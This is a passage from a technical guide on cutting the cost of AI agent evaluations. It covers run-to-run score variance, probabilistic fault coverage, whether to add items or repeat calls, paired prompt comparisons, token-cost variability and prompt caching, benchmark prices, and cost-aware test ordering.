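Averaging over many items cancels out much of this variation but not all of it. For the 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. The spread can be wider on a weaker model. Three passes of the coding agent Codex with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%.

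### Coverage as a probability

Coverage treats a test as either exercising a requirement or not, so a second test that exercises the same requirement adds nothing. That no longer holds when an item reveals a fault on only some of its calls. If each call reveals the fault with chance p, independently of the others, r calls reveal it with chance

1 − (1 − p)^r

For p = 0.5, this is 50% with one call, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. The second call adds 25 percentage points even though it is an exact duplicate of the first.

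For a whole plan S, which can include several calls on the same item, let p_if be the chance that call i reveals fault f. The expected number of faults revealed is

F(S) = Σ_f [1 − Π (1 − p_if)], with the product over the calls i in S

The product is the chance that every call misses the fault. Ordinary coverage is the special case without randomness, where every p_if is 0 or 1 and a fault contributes 1 if the plan includes a call that reveals it and 0 otherwise.

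Suppose each call on a date item has a 0.5 chance of revealing the February fault, and each call on a currency item has a 0.2 chance of revealing a rounding fault. The greedy algorithm always takes the call that adds most to F.

| Call | Gain from a date item | Gain from a currency item | Greedy picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 | Date |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | Date |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.20 | Currency |

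The greedy algorithm tests for the date fault a second time before moving on to the currency item, because retesting for a likely fault that one call may have missed is worth more than testing for an unlikely one for the first time. A tester who counted only coverage would have moved on after one call.

A new call's gain for each fault is p_if times the chance that all the earlier calls missed it. That gain is never negative and can only shrink as the plan grows. These two properties guarantee that, for a fixed number of calls, greedy selection also reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of F here.

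The values of p are hard to find. Software testers face a similar problem, since a test can execute a faulty line without revealing the fault. Chen and colleagues measured how the probability of detection rose with coverage for 231 real faults, and they propose a method called probabilistic coupling to approximate that probability for a given fault. However, the randomness in their study comes from which tests are in the suite, and running the same tests again would normally give the same results.

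The formula also assumes that repeated calls are independent, and uncertainty about p can break this assumption. Suppose half of the date items always reveal the February fault and the other half never do, but the team doesn't know which are which. Calling one randomly chosen date item has a 50% chance of revealing the fault. Calling the same item again leaves the chance at 50%, while calling a second date item raises it to about 75%. When the team has several items that might reveal the same fault, and only a rough idea of how often each one does, it should try different items before repeating one.

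### What a single failure proves

F counts a fault as found once a call reveals it, but the team also has to recognise that something has changed. An item with a pass probability of 0.9 fails on one call in ten even when nothing is wrong. If the weekly subset had 50 such items, about five would fail every week.

How strongly a single failure suggests that a prompt change damaged an item depends on how reliably the item passed before. Suppose the team expects this week's prompt to have damaged 5% of the items, lowering their pass probability to 0.7. The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an item is damaged, given that it has just failed once.

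| Pass probability before the change | Chance that the failed item has really got worse |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 7% |

These figures support Anthropic's advice to build regression evals from items that nearly always pass, since one failure on such an item is almost enough to detect a regression. A failure on an item that used to pass 90% of the time is only a reason to investigate further.

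Looking further is expensive. To tell a pass probability p₁ from p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists), each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² calls

For pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, this is 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or 59 calls. At $1.60 a call, testing a single item on the new version would cost $94, which is more than the team's weekly budget. The old version would need another 59 calls. Even if the team knew the old pass probability exactly, it would still need about 24 calls on the new version.

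Bigger changes are much easier to establish. If an item used to pass 90% of the time, three failures in a row have a probability of one in a thousand unless something has changed. The team can therefore rerun an item that fails unexpectedly two or three times and catch a complete break at little cost. It should judge by the reruns alone, because it picked the item for having failed. (If it checks the result after every call and stops when the evidence looks convincing, it also needs a stopping rule that allows for the repeated checks.)

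To detect a moderate drop, it is better to test a group of items with the same suspected cause. Five calls on each of the twelve items that require the agent to delete files would cost $96. Those 60 calls are about enough to detect a fall in the items' average pass probability from 0.9 to 0.7, which is more useful than what 59 calls on one of the twelve would show.

### More items or more calls

For the overall score, repeated calls are usually poor value. Let V_b be the variance of the pass probabilities between items, and let V_w be the average of p(1 − p), the variance between calls within an item. If the team makes r calls on an item and averages them, the result has a variance of V_b from the choice of item plus V_w/r from the calls. Averaging over n randomly chosen items gives a score with variance

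V_b/n + V_w/(nr)

More items reduce both terms, but more calls per item reduce only the second.

A team can estimate V_w from two identical runs. Two calls on the same item disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so V_w is half the share of items whose result changes between runs. In *WatchPoint* about 12% changed, which gives a V_w of 0.06. If the team's agent behaves similarly and passes 73% of its items, the total variance of one call on a random item is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, so V_b is 0.197 − 0.06 = 0.137. The table shows three ways to divide 50 calls among items.

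| Items | Calls per item | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6.3 points |
| 25 | 2 | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 5 | 12.2 points |

For a given list of items, repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + V_w/V_b, because even infinitely many calls would leave the term V_b/n. Zhou and colleagues measured this limit on their 99 problems and found a median of 1.34 across 14 models, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited repetition would make the error bar 14% narrower.

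Miller's evenly spread pass probabilities would give a ceiling of 3. The measured ceiling is much lower because few problems were in the middle: about 80% passed on all five runs or failed on all five. However, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that the ceiling would differ at other temperatures. The ceiling is 1.44 with the values assumed for the team.

All this concerns the wider population of tasks. If the team only wants to know how its agent performs on these particular 500 items and runs every one of them, V_b drops out, and the variance is V_w/(nr). One full run then has a standard deviation of √(0.06/500), or 1.1 points, which is in line with the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. (Zhou and colleagues point out a common mistake here. Treating five calls on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results gives error bars that are half as wide as they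 should be for new problems, for the same reason that clustered standard errors are needed, and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.)

Repeats become attractive when items are hard to come by. Suppose adding an item costs a, for writing it and checking its grader, and a call costs c. A budget B then pays for n = B/(a + rc) items. Substituting this into the variance gives

(V_b + V_w/r)(a + rc)/B

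Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on r, namely V_b × rc, which grows with r, and V_w × a/r, which shrinks. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

r = √[(a/c) × (V_w/V_b)]

Rules of this kind are older than language models. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) credits Bodoff and Li with deriving cost-based rules from generalizability theory, a statistical framework for measurements with several sources of error.

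If a new item costs the team $40 and a call costs $1.60, the formula gives 3.3, so about three calls per item would be right for an evaluation that runs once. A team that uses the item every week for a year should divide the $40 by 52. The formula then gives 0.46, and since r can't be less than 1, the answer is one call. One call is also the answer for the 500 items the team already has, because a is zero for them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that their five calls per problem would be optimal only if a new problem cost as much as 73 to 88 calls.

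A few repeated calls are still worthwhile as a check. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that one call per item may give exactly the right score without the team being able to know it. If a team wants the average over five calls on each of 880 items, and the five always agree, one call per item is enough. But a team that has made only one call per item can't rule out that the other four would have disagreed.

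Their solution is to call every item once and a random quarter of them a second time. They then use the disagreements between the two calls to bound the error in the score. On most configurations of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing 1,100 of the planned calls at random, with the same total number of calls and a median reduction of 30.6%. The team could do the same in its quarterly run by calling 125 of the 500 items twice. This would cost an extra $200 and estimate the share of unstable items to within about three percentage points, which is enough to calculate V_w.

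Once a team knows which items are unstable, it can repeat those more often. *Position* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that makes the number of calls on each item proportional to the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)). An item that passes half the time gets about five times as many calls as one that passes 99% of the time. This estimates the score on a fixed set efficiently, but it gives the fewest repeats to the reliable items, where a failure would be most informative. The allocation also depends on the old pass probabilities, so a team looking for regressions should keep at least one call on each item it cares about.

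### Comparing two versions on the same items

The team can't tell from a weekly score of 70% alone whether this week's prompt is better or worse than the previous one. It should run a paired comparison, which uses the same items for both prompts, subtracts the old result from the new one on each item, and averages the differences. An item that is hard for both versions then does not affect the outcome.

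If V_d is the variance between items in how much the pass probability changed, and calls vary equally under both versions, the variance of the average difference is

V_d/n + 2V_w/(nr)

V_b no longer appears, and V_d is usually much smaller. V_d may be close to zero for a prompt edit that leaves most items unchanged. With one call per item and version, the team's figures give a standard deviation of 4.9 points for 50 shared items, compared with 8.9 points for two separate random samples of 50 items.

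Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that variation between calls usually contributes more to a paired difference than variation between items. Repeating calls therefore helps much more when comparing models than when scoring one. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the difference between two models that each pass about half must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. Either pairing or averaging over many calls reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

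This is compatible with the low ceiling that Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured single scores. Wang's most extreme example, which is also the most like a prompt edit, compares two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to the choice of items was only about a sixth of that due to the calls. In such a case, a second call on an old item is nearly as good as a call on a new one. It is never better for estimating the average difference, so a team with unused items should still run those first. Repeats are useful when the relevant items run out, as they would with HumanEval or the twelve items about deleting files.

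If the team reuses the old prompt's results from last quarter's full run, it can spend the whole $80 on the new prompt. But if the provider has updated the model since then, the comparison mixes the effect of the update with that of the prompt. Running both prompts in the same week avoids this, but it leaves only 25 items for each prompt and raises the standard deviation to 6.9 points.

Even the better of these two options can detect only large changes. With a standard deviation of 4.9 points, a difference has to be about 14 points for the team to have an 80% chance of noticing it. Comparing all 500 items would reduce this to about 4 points. Using the median spread they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a difference of two points requires 9 full runs of SWE-bench Verified per version, and a difference of one point requires 36. At $800 a run, establishing a two-point improvement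 would cost the team $14,400.

### Why the best-looking subset disappoints

Random results also affect the choice of subset. Testers who plot a Pareto front of coverage against running time can measure the coverage of every subset without error. A team that replaces coverage with expected failures or prediction error can only estimate these quantities, and a search for the best subset tends to pick subsets whose estimates are too optimistic.

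Suppose the team wants to find failures and looks at last quarter's run, in which the agent failed 135 of 500 items. It could choose 50 of the failed items, and a front based on that run would show 50 failures for 50 calls. If the agent hasn't changed since then, some results will still differ. With 12% of items changing their result between identical runs, about 60 would change, and 30 of those would go from fail to pass. So 22% of last quarter's failures would pass this time, and the subset would produce about 39 failures, which is still good but fewer than the front showed.

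Searching through more subsets makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 subsets each cost $80 and would reveal 15 failures on average, and the team's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of three. The highest estimate will be around 22 or 23, even though all the subsets are equally good. This assumes the errors are independent. Real subsets share items, which reduces the exaggeration, but NSGA-II can evaluate thousands of subsets in one run. A front keeps the highest estimates at every cost, so most of its points are likely to be too optimistic. It also leaves out good subsets whose estimates happened to be low, because subsets with overestimated results appear to dominate them.

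Smola gives an example of how large the gap can become. In the table where few models shared any scores, five chosen benchmarks were predicted, from the estimated correlations, to explain 75.6% of the variance in a model's other scores. On models held out from the estimate, the explained variance was −8.5%, which is worse than guessing each benchmark's average. On the much larger MMLU table, the predicted figure was 92.1% and the actual one 92.0%. The errors in the first table came mainly from having too few models rather than from repeated calls, but the effect on the choice is the same.

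The remedy is to judge the chosen subsets on results that were not used to choose them. After a year, the team could use the first three quarterly runs to search for a front and the fourth to recalculate the value of each point. If the values of two points then differ by less than the likely error, the team has no good reason to choose the more expensive one.

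## Cost when every test consumes tokens

The fifth premise has three parts: the team knows what each item costs before the run, the cost of a subset is the sum of its items' costs, and choosing the subset costs less than it saves. Software testers can usually take the first two for granted. A unit test does nearly the same work every time, and Yoo and Harman counted processor instructions so that their cost measure wouldn't depend on the computer. But an agent's work depends on the steps it takes during the run, so the team learns the exact cost of a call only after it ends.

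### The same item at different prices

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt every item in SWE-bench Verified four times with OpenHands. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on an item cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per item than GPT-5 on average, so one model's records are a poor guide to another's costs.

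Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the variation more closely, with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Under identical conditions, the typical spread was a factor of 1.34 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). With that spread, the highest and lowest of four runs would differ by a factor of about 1.9 on average, close to the figure from Bai and colleagues. The spread in dollars was almost proportional to the average cost, so the costs of expensive items are also the hardest to predict.

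For an item with no records, one trial call is a better guide to token use than the agent's own estimate or a human difficulty rating. Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual token use, and all eight models guessed too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself. Human ratings were not much better. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

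### Staying within the budget

If the team chooses 50 items with an expected total of $80, it will overspend in roughly half of all weeks. To limit the chance of overspending to 5%, it can require

Σμ_i + 1.645 × √(Σσ_i²) ≤ B

where μ_i is the expected cost of item i, σ_i is the standard deviation of that cost, and B is the budget. Smékal's spread corresponds to a σ_i of about 30% of μ_i. With 50 items that each cost $1.60 on average, the total then has a standard deviation of only $3.39, because expensive and cheap calls largely cancel out. The rule allows 46 items instead of 50.

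A few expensive items weaken this cancelling. If 45 of the 50 items cost $1 each and the other five cost $7 each, the expected total is still $80, but the standard deviation rises to $5.11.

The formula assumes that costs vary independently, but a change to the system can make every item more expensive at once. When Smékal cut a full task specification down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 29.7%, and by 115% on one task. Raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the typical cost by almost five. At that rate, the team's $80 run would cost over $380, and a safety margin based on independent errors would not cover the increase.

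The remedy is to measure the new price level early. Smékal learned from four tasks which settings were relatively expensive, then ran the fifth task once, for 11 cents. This predicted the fifth task's cost under other settings with a median error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. The team can do something similar by comparing its first ten calls each week with last quarter's costs for the same items. With Smékal's spread, this estimates an overall price change to within about 13%. If the total looks too high, the team should drop some of the remaining items at random, because dropping the most expensive ones would change the mix of difficulty. (Ten calls say little about individual items. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* ran each task ten times in each of two conditions, and warns that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise.)

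A spending limit on each call gives a firmer guarantee, since 50 calls with a limit of $4 can never cost more than $200. METR (2026) describes the score at a fixed expenditure as the typical way to report evaluations. The limit becomes part of the item because the agent has to solve the task for $4, so the team must use the same limit in its quarterly runs. A reasonable limit probably loses few successes. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The agents viewed and edited the same files more often as the cost rose.

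### Hard items at their real price

In Bai and colleagues' data, items that used more tokens had lower pass rates. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the problems that no model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents can't detect when a task is beyond their ability, so they keep retrying and rereading.

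The earlier example with 100 hard and 400 easy items assumed that every call costs the same. Under that assumption, drawing 25 of each found nearly 50% more failures than random sampling and estimated the score almost as precisely. The result changes if a hard item costs $3.20 and an easy one $1.20, which keeps the full run at $800.

| Items drawn | Expected cost | Failures found, on average | Standard deviation of the weighted estimate |
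|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hard, 40 easy | $80.00 | 13.5 | 5.5 points |
| 25 hard, 25 easy | $110.00 | 19.7 | 6.3 points |
| 18 hard, 18 easy | $79.20 | 14.2 | 7.5 points |
| 25 hard | $80.00 | 15.0 | no unbiased estimate |
| 8 hard, 45 easy | $79.60 | 13.2 | 5.5 points |

For $80, the equal split finds only 5% more failures than the proportional draw in the first row, and its estimate is much noisier. Asgari and colleagues also found a large advantage per task but a small one per dollar.

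The last row uses a rule from survey statistics that draws items from each group in proportion to Nσ/√c, where N is the group's size, σ is the standard deviation of its results and c is the cost of one item. At these prices, the rule is no better than a proportional draw. Buying only easy items would underestimate the failure rate, even though $80 pays for 66 of them, because their failure rate is 19% and the true rate is 27%.

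### Why the cost of a subset is not a simple sum

Most of what an agent sends to the model is text the model has already processed. Providers therefore offer prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt and makes it cheaper to reuse. For an older model, Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* lists prices per million tokens of $15 for input, $18.75 for writing to the cache and $1.50 for reading from it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no extra charge.

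Suppose every item starts with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At the older prices, writing these tokens to the cache for the first item costs $0.375, and reading them for each later item costs $0.03, so they cost $1.85 across 50 items. But the provider stores the text only once the first response starts. If the team starts all 50 items at once, each one incurs the write price, and the total is $18.75. The team can avoid the extra cost by starting one item first and the rest once its response begins.

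Delays within a call also affect its cost. The cache's five-minute lifetime runs from the start of the last request, so the entry expires if the agent waits six minutes for a slow test suite. Reprocessing a 100,000-token conversation then costs $1.88 instead of $0.15. The same item can therefore cost more on a busy machine. A one-hour cache prevents this, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price.

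Token counts alone do not determine cost. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest part of the cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing text.

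Items from the same software project can share the cost of setting up an environment. Suppose the 500 items come from 12 projects, and setting up each project's environment costs $3 in machine time. Setup then adds $36 to the $800 cost of the full run. For a random 50 items from ten projects, it adds $30 to the $80 cost, so the subset costs 13% of a full run instead of 10%. Using fewer projects would save money but make the results less informative if items from the same project are correlated. An integer program can handle this trade-off by giving each project its own 0-or-1 variable with a cost of $3.

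The cost of an extra item can also depend on the payment plan. On a flat-rate plan, an extra item costs nothing until the team reaches its quota. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculated costs from list prices because all its runs used flat-rate plans.

For agents, these effects are usually small compared with the cost of the calls, as long as the team doesn't start every item at once. Adding up recorded costs is accurate enough for planning a budget.

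### Money and waiting time

Waiting time doesn't add up in this way when items run in parallel. A run takes at least as long as its longest item, and at least the total machine time divided by the number of machines. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spread its runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

Suppose the team's items take 12 minutes on average, one of them takes 90 minutes, and the team has 100 machines. The full run needs 6,000 minutes of machine time, or 60 minutes on each machine, so the 90-minute item determines when it ends. A 50-item subset that includes this item also takes 90 minutes, so the team saves $720 but no time. Replacing the item with a shorter one would shorten the run, though it would barely reduce the cost.

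Saving money can also conflict with saving time. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have offered batch processing at half price to customers who can wait up to a day. This suits quiz questions and grading, but an agent that makes 45 requests in sequence would have to wait for 45 batches. Methods that pick each item after seeing the previous result cause similar delays. Run this way, fifty items of 12 minutes each would take ten hours. In their survey, Ling and colleagues recommend reporting waiting time separately from the numbers of items, model calls, judge calls and human reviews. A team that cares about both money and time can treat them as separate axes of a Pareto front.

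### What full runs cost in 2026

The table uses figures that Hugging Face published in April 2026, mostly from the live Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The last column divides the highest cost by the number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | One full run | Highest cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.19–$77 | $0.75 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31–$180 | $3.60 |
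| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $5–$1,610 | $5.40 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $2–$510 | $11 |
| GAIA (general assistant) | 165 | $7.80–$2,829 | $17 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $4–$1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench (replicating papers) | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |

Evaluations can cost more than the upper figures. The leaderboard's researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Prices can also fall quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release.

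The choice of agent can affect cost more than the choice of items. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and framework scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. Switching to the second would save a team nearly as much as running a tenth of the items, without any sampling error. This only helps if the team is free to change the system it uses, since the evaluation is supposed to test that system.

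The most expensive benchmarks in the table are also among the smallest. A tenth of PaperBench is two papers, too few to estimate a score. Hugging Face reports that agent benchmarks can shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while preserving rankings, compared with 100 to 200 for quiz benchmarks. Repeating calls offsets such savings, since eight calls per item would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

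### When choosing pays for itself

The formula that Rosenblum and Weyuker took from Leung and White compares the cost of analysis with the saving on one run. A team that reuses its subset can spread the cost of choosing over many runs. Let S be that cost in dollars, F the cost of a full run, q the share of F that the subset costs, and m the number of later runs. Choosing a subset is cheaper than repeating the full run if S + mqF < mF, or

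S < m(1 − q)F

Suppose the team has to buy 20 full runs, at a cost of F each, to fill a response matrix, and then uses a 10% subset. Each later run saves 0.9F, so the total savings exceed the initial 20F after 23 runs. If the subset has to contain half the items, this takes 41 runs.

This team could never afford a full run every week, so careful selection should be compared with a random subset, which needs no records. In experiments by Bowyer and colleagues, random sampling needed about 27% of the items to match mRMR with 10%. If F is the cost of a full run, careful selection therefore saves 0.17F per run, not 0.9F. Those experiments used records from 30 earlier models. If the team had to buy 30 full runs to get such records, careful selection would start to save money on the 177th weekly run, after more than three years.

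The subset is unlikely to last that long. If the team rebuilds it at every quarterly change of model, m is about 13. The team should then spend at most 11.7F on choosing the subset if the alternative is a full run, or 2.2F (about $1,800) if the alternative is a random subset of equal accuracy. These limits include staff time, and at $100 an hour, one engineer's day costs as much as a full run.

Runs that the team buys for other reasons don't count towards S, so grouping items by their pass counts in the quarterly runs costs almost nothing extra. Published records can also reduce S to nearly zero, though not for a team's private items. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has released the logs of all 21,730 of its agent runs. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) released WILD, a response matrix with 65 models and 109,564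 items.

When records are free, the remaining question is how many calls they save. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) stored the text of earlier models' answers as well as their scores. Their method compares a new model's answers to a few questions with the earlier models' answers, and predicts its score from the scores of the models that answered most similarly. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

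| Questions put to the new model | MedQA: plain average | MedQA: stored answers | MATH: plain average | MATH: stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

Helm and colleagues report that their approach can match the error of a plain average with less than a tenth as many questions. This holds for very small samples, where the plain average is so inaccurate that guessing the earlier models' mean score, without using any questions, can do better. With 64 questions, their approach has a small advantage on MedQA, a medical exam, but the plain average is clearly more accurate on MATH.

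### Methods that include cost

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, deal with the cost of grading. A cheap grader, such as a small model, marks every answer, and an expensive one, such as a person, marks a random share p. The estimate is the average cheap grade plus a correction from the answers that both have marked, much like the corrected average (AIPW) that Zhang and colleagues tested. The best share is

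p = √[(c_g/c_h) × D/(V − D)]

where c_g and c_h are the prices of a cheap and an expensive grade, V is the variance of the expensive grades, and D is the average squared difference between the two. If D exceeds V × c_h/(c_h + c_g), the cheap grader is too inaccurate to help, and the expensive one should mark everything.

Suppose a person charges $5 to mark an answer and a model charges $0.05, they disagree on 8% of answers, and the pass rate is 73%. Then V is 0.197, D is 0.08 and p is 8.3%, so the person marks about one answer in 12. This costs 51% as much as reaching the same precision with the person marking every answer.

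The saving depends on having plenty of answers to grade, and the formula omits the cost of producing them. If each answer costs $1.60 to produce, that amount is added to the price of the cheap grade, because the team pays it for every item. The best p then rises to 47% and the saving falls from 49% to 12%. The method is therefore useful for chat answers that need human graders, but much less useful for agents. It saves nothing on SWE-bench, where running the project's tests already grades the fix.

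Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a version without a fixed share, which sends an answer to the expensive grader more often when the cheap one's grade is less certain. On comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, this version reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the usual grading budget, using settings learned from comparisons of other models. It improved most on a fixed share when some answers were much harder to grade than others. When the researchers had no data from other models, they first had the expensive grader mark 200 answers to learn the settings, and the improvement was smaller. A team with 50 items a week would need a month to collect that many.

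Krumdick and colleagues instead reduce the number of tokens used by the items themselves. They repeatedly pick the item with the most information per expected token, updating their estimate of the model's abilities after each answer. They measure information with a version of Fisher information that covers several abilities at once, and estimate an item's token count by averaging over earlier models. An item with half as much information as another is the better choice if it is expected to use a quarter as many tokens.

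Accounting for token use when selecting items cut the tokens needed to predict scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of seven points, from 141,000 to 22,000, about 85%. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens, without regard to information, did much worse. The token-aware method picked many short reading and general-knowledge questions and avoided intermediate algebra, which the version that ignored token use had often chosen. Avoiding algebra is reasonable if the other questions predict algebra scores well enough, but it could miss a regression that affects only algebra.

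The saving of 119,000 tokens is large as a percentage but small in absolute terms, since an agent in Ayyad and colleagues' data used more than a million tokens on an average item. The method seems likely to save more on agent items, because their costs within one run differed by a factor of up to 492. However, Krumdick and colleagues used mainly short tasks with clear answers, and they warn that the results may not apply to long ones. With agents, dividing by cost would also favour easy items, so a team that tries it should keep a fixed share of hard items in the subset.

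## Ordering items so that a run can stop early

A team that knows its budget can choose a subset of items to fit it. Sometimes the team doesn't know its budget in advance, because an engineer may need an answer by noon or the calls may cost twice as much as last quarter. Prioritisation keeps every item and orders them so that the results are as useful as possible whenever the run ends.

### Scoring an order

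Testers usually score an order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a measure that Rothermel and colleagues introduced. Suppose a suite has n tests and reveals m faults, and let TF_i be the position of the first test that reveals fault i. Then

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_m)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

The average percentage of faults detected (APFD) is the area under a curve that plots the share of faults found against the share of tests run. It is close to 1 if the first few tests reveal all the faults and close to 0 if only the last few reveal any.

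APFD treats all tests as equally expensive and all faults as equally serious. In 2001, Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel dropped both assumptions. If t_j is the cost of the test in position j and f_i is the severity of fault i, their version is

APFDc = Σ f_i × (t_TFi + … + t_n − ½t_TFi) / (Σ t_j × Σ f_i)

The bracket is the money still unspent when fault i comes to light, counting the test that reveals it as half finished.

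For example, an evaluation might have four items. A costs $4 and reveals a date fault and a currency fault. B costs $1 and reveals a threading fault, C costs $1 and reveals the same date fault as A, and D costs $2 and reveals nothing. All three faults are equally severe.

| Order | Positions where the three faults first appear | APFD | APFDc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 2 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
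| B, C, A, D | 1, 2, 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| D, C, B, A | 2, 3, 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

For the top row, APFD is 1 − 4/12 + 1/8, and APFDc is (6 + 6 + 3.5)/(8 × 3). Starting with A is best if only the number of items matters, but two quick items can reveal two faults before A finishes.

Both measures require knowing the faults, so researchers use them after the run to compare orders. Before the run, the team has only estimates. If each item can reveal only its own fault, expected cost-aware detection is highest when items run in descending order of their chance of failure per dollar. In the earlier example with prices, that chance is 19% per dollar for a hard item and 16% for an easy one, so the hard items should go first, though the difference is small.

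### Ordering tests by several objectives

*Empirical Evaluation of Pareto Efficient Multi-objective Regression Test Case Prioritisation* (Epitropakis, Yoo and colleagues, 2015) applied Pareto dominance to orderings of tests instead of subsets. The study used 22 version changes in six programs. Five were Unix tools with seeded faults. The sixth was the database MySQL, which had over a million lines of code, 2,005 tests and 20 real faults from its bug tracker.

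The three objectives were how early an order covers the program's statements, the statements changed since the last version, and the faults that tests revealed in the past. Each was calculated like APFDc, with cost measured in instructions executed. Two genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and Two-Archive, searched for orders that no other order dominated. The study compared them with three versions of the "additional greedy" algorithm, one for each objective.

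On actual fault detection, the genetic algorithms beat greedy ordering by statement coverage in 13 or 14 of the 22 cases and lost in 6 to 8, depending on the variant. NSGA-II beat greedy ordering by changed code in ten cases and lost in ten. The table gives the average APFDc for five of the cases.

| Program and version | Greedy: statements | Greedy: changed code | Greedy: past faults | NSGA-II | Two-Archive |
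|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make, v4 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| gzip, v4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| sed, v3 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.880 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| sed, v7 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| MySQL, v2 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.719 |

Using several objectives gives some protection against an objective that orders the tests badly. On make, an order based on coverage alone left the faults undetected until almost the end, and the genetic algorithms avoided this because they also used past faults. However, on MySQL, the only large program and the only one with real faults, all three greedy orders did better than the genetic algorithms. The figures for the genetic algorithms are averages over all the orders on their Pareto fronts, and a tester has to pick one of those orders without knowing which is best.

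The search took almost nine days on MySQL. Epitropakis and colleagues cut this to just over a minute by merging statements executed by exactly the same tests, which reduced about 447,000 statements to 916 groups without losing any information.

### The running score

An order that finds failures early gives a misleading score until the run is nearly complete. The table continues the example with 100 hard and 400 easy items, where the true score is 73%. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

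| Money spent | Failures found, hard items first | Running score, hard items first | Failures found, random order | Running score, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 15 | 40% | 13.5 | 73% ± 6.0 |
| $160 | 30 | 40% | 27 | 73% ± 4.0 |
| $320 | 60 | 40% | 54 | 73% ± 2.4 |
| $560 | 97.5 | 67.5% | 94.5 | 73% ± 1.3 |
| $800 | 135 | 73% | 135 | 73% |

If the team runs the items in random order, the items run so far are always a random sample of the full set, so the team can stop at any point and still have an unbiased estimate. If it runs the hard items first, the running score is 33 points too low when it has spent $80.

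As a compromise, the team can run the few items it has chosen for this week's edit first, then the rest in random order. It should report the chosen items separately and estimate the score from the randomly ordered ones.

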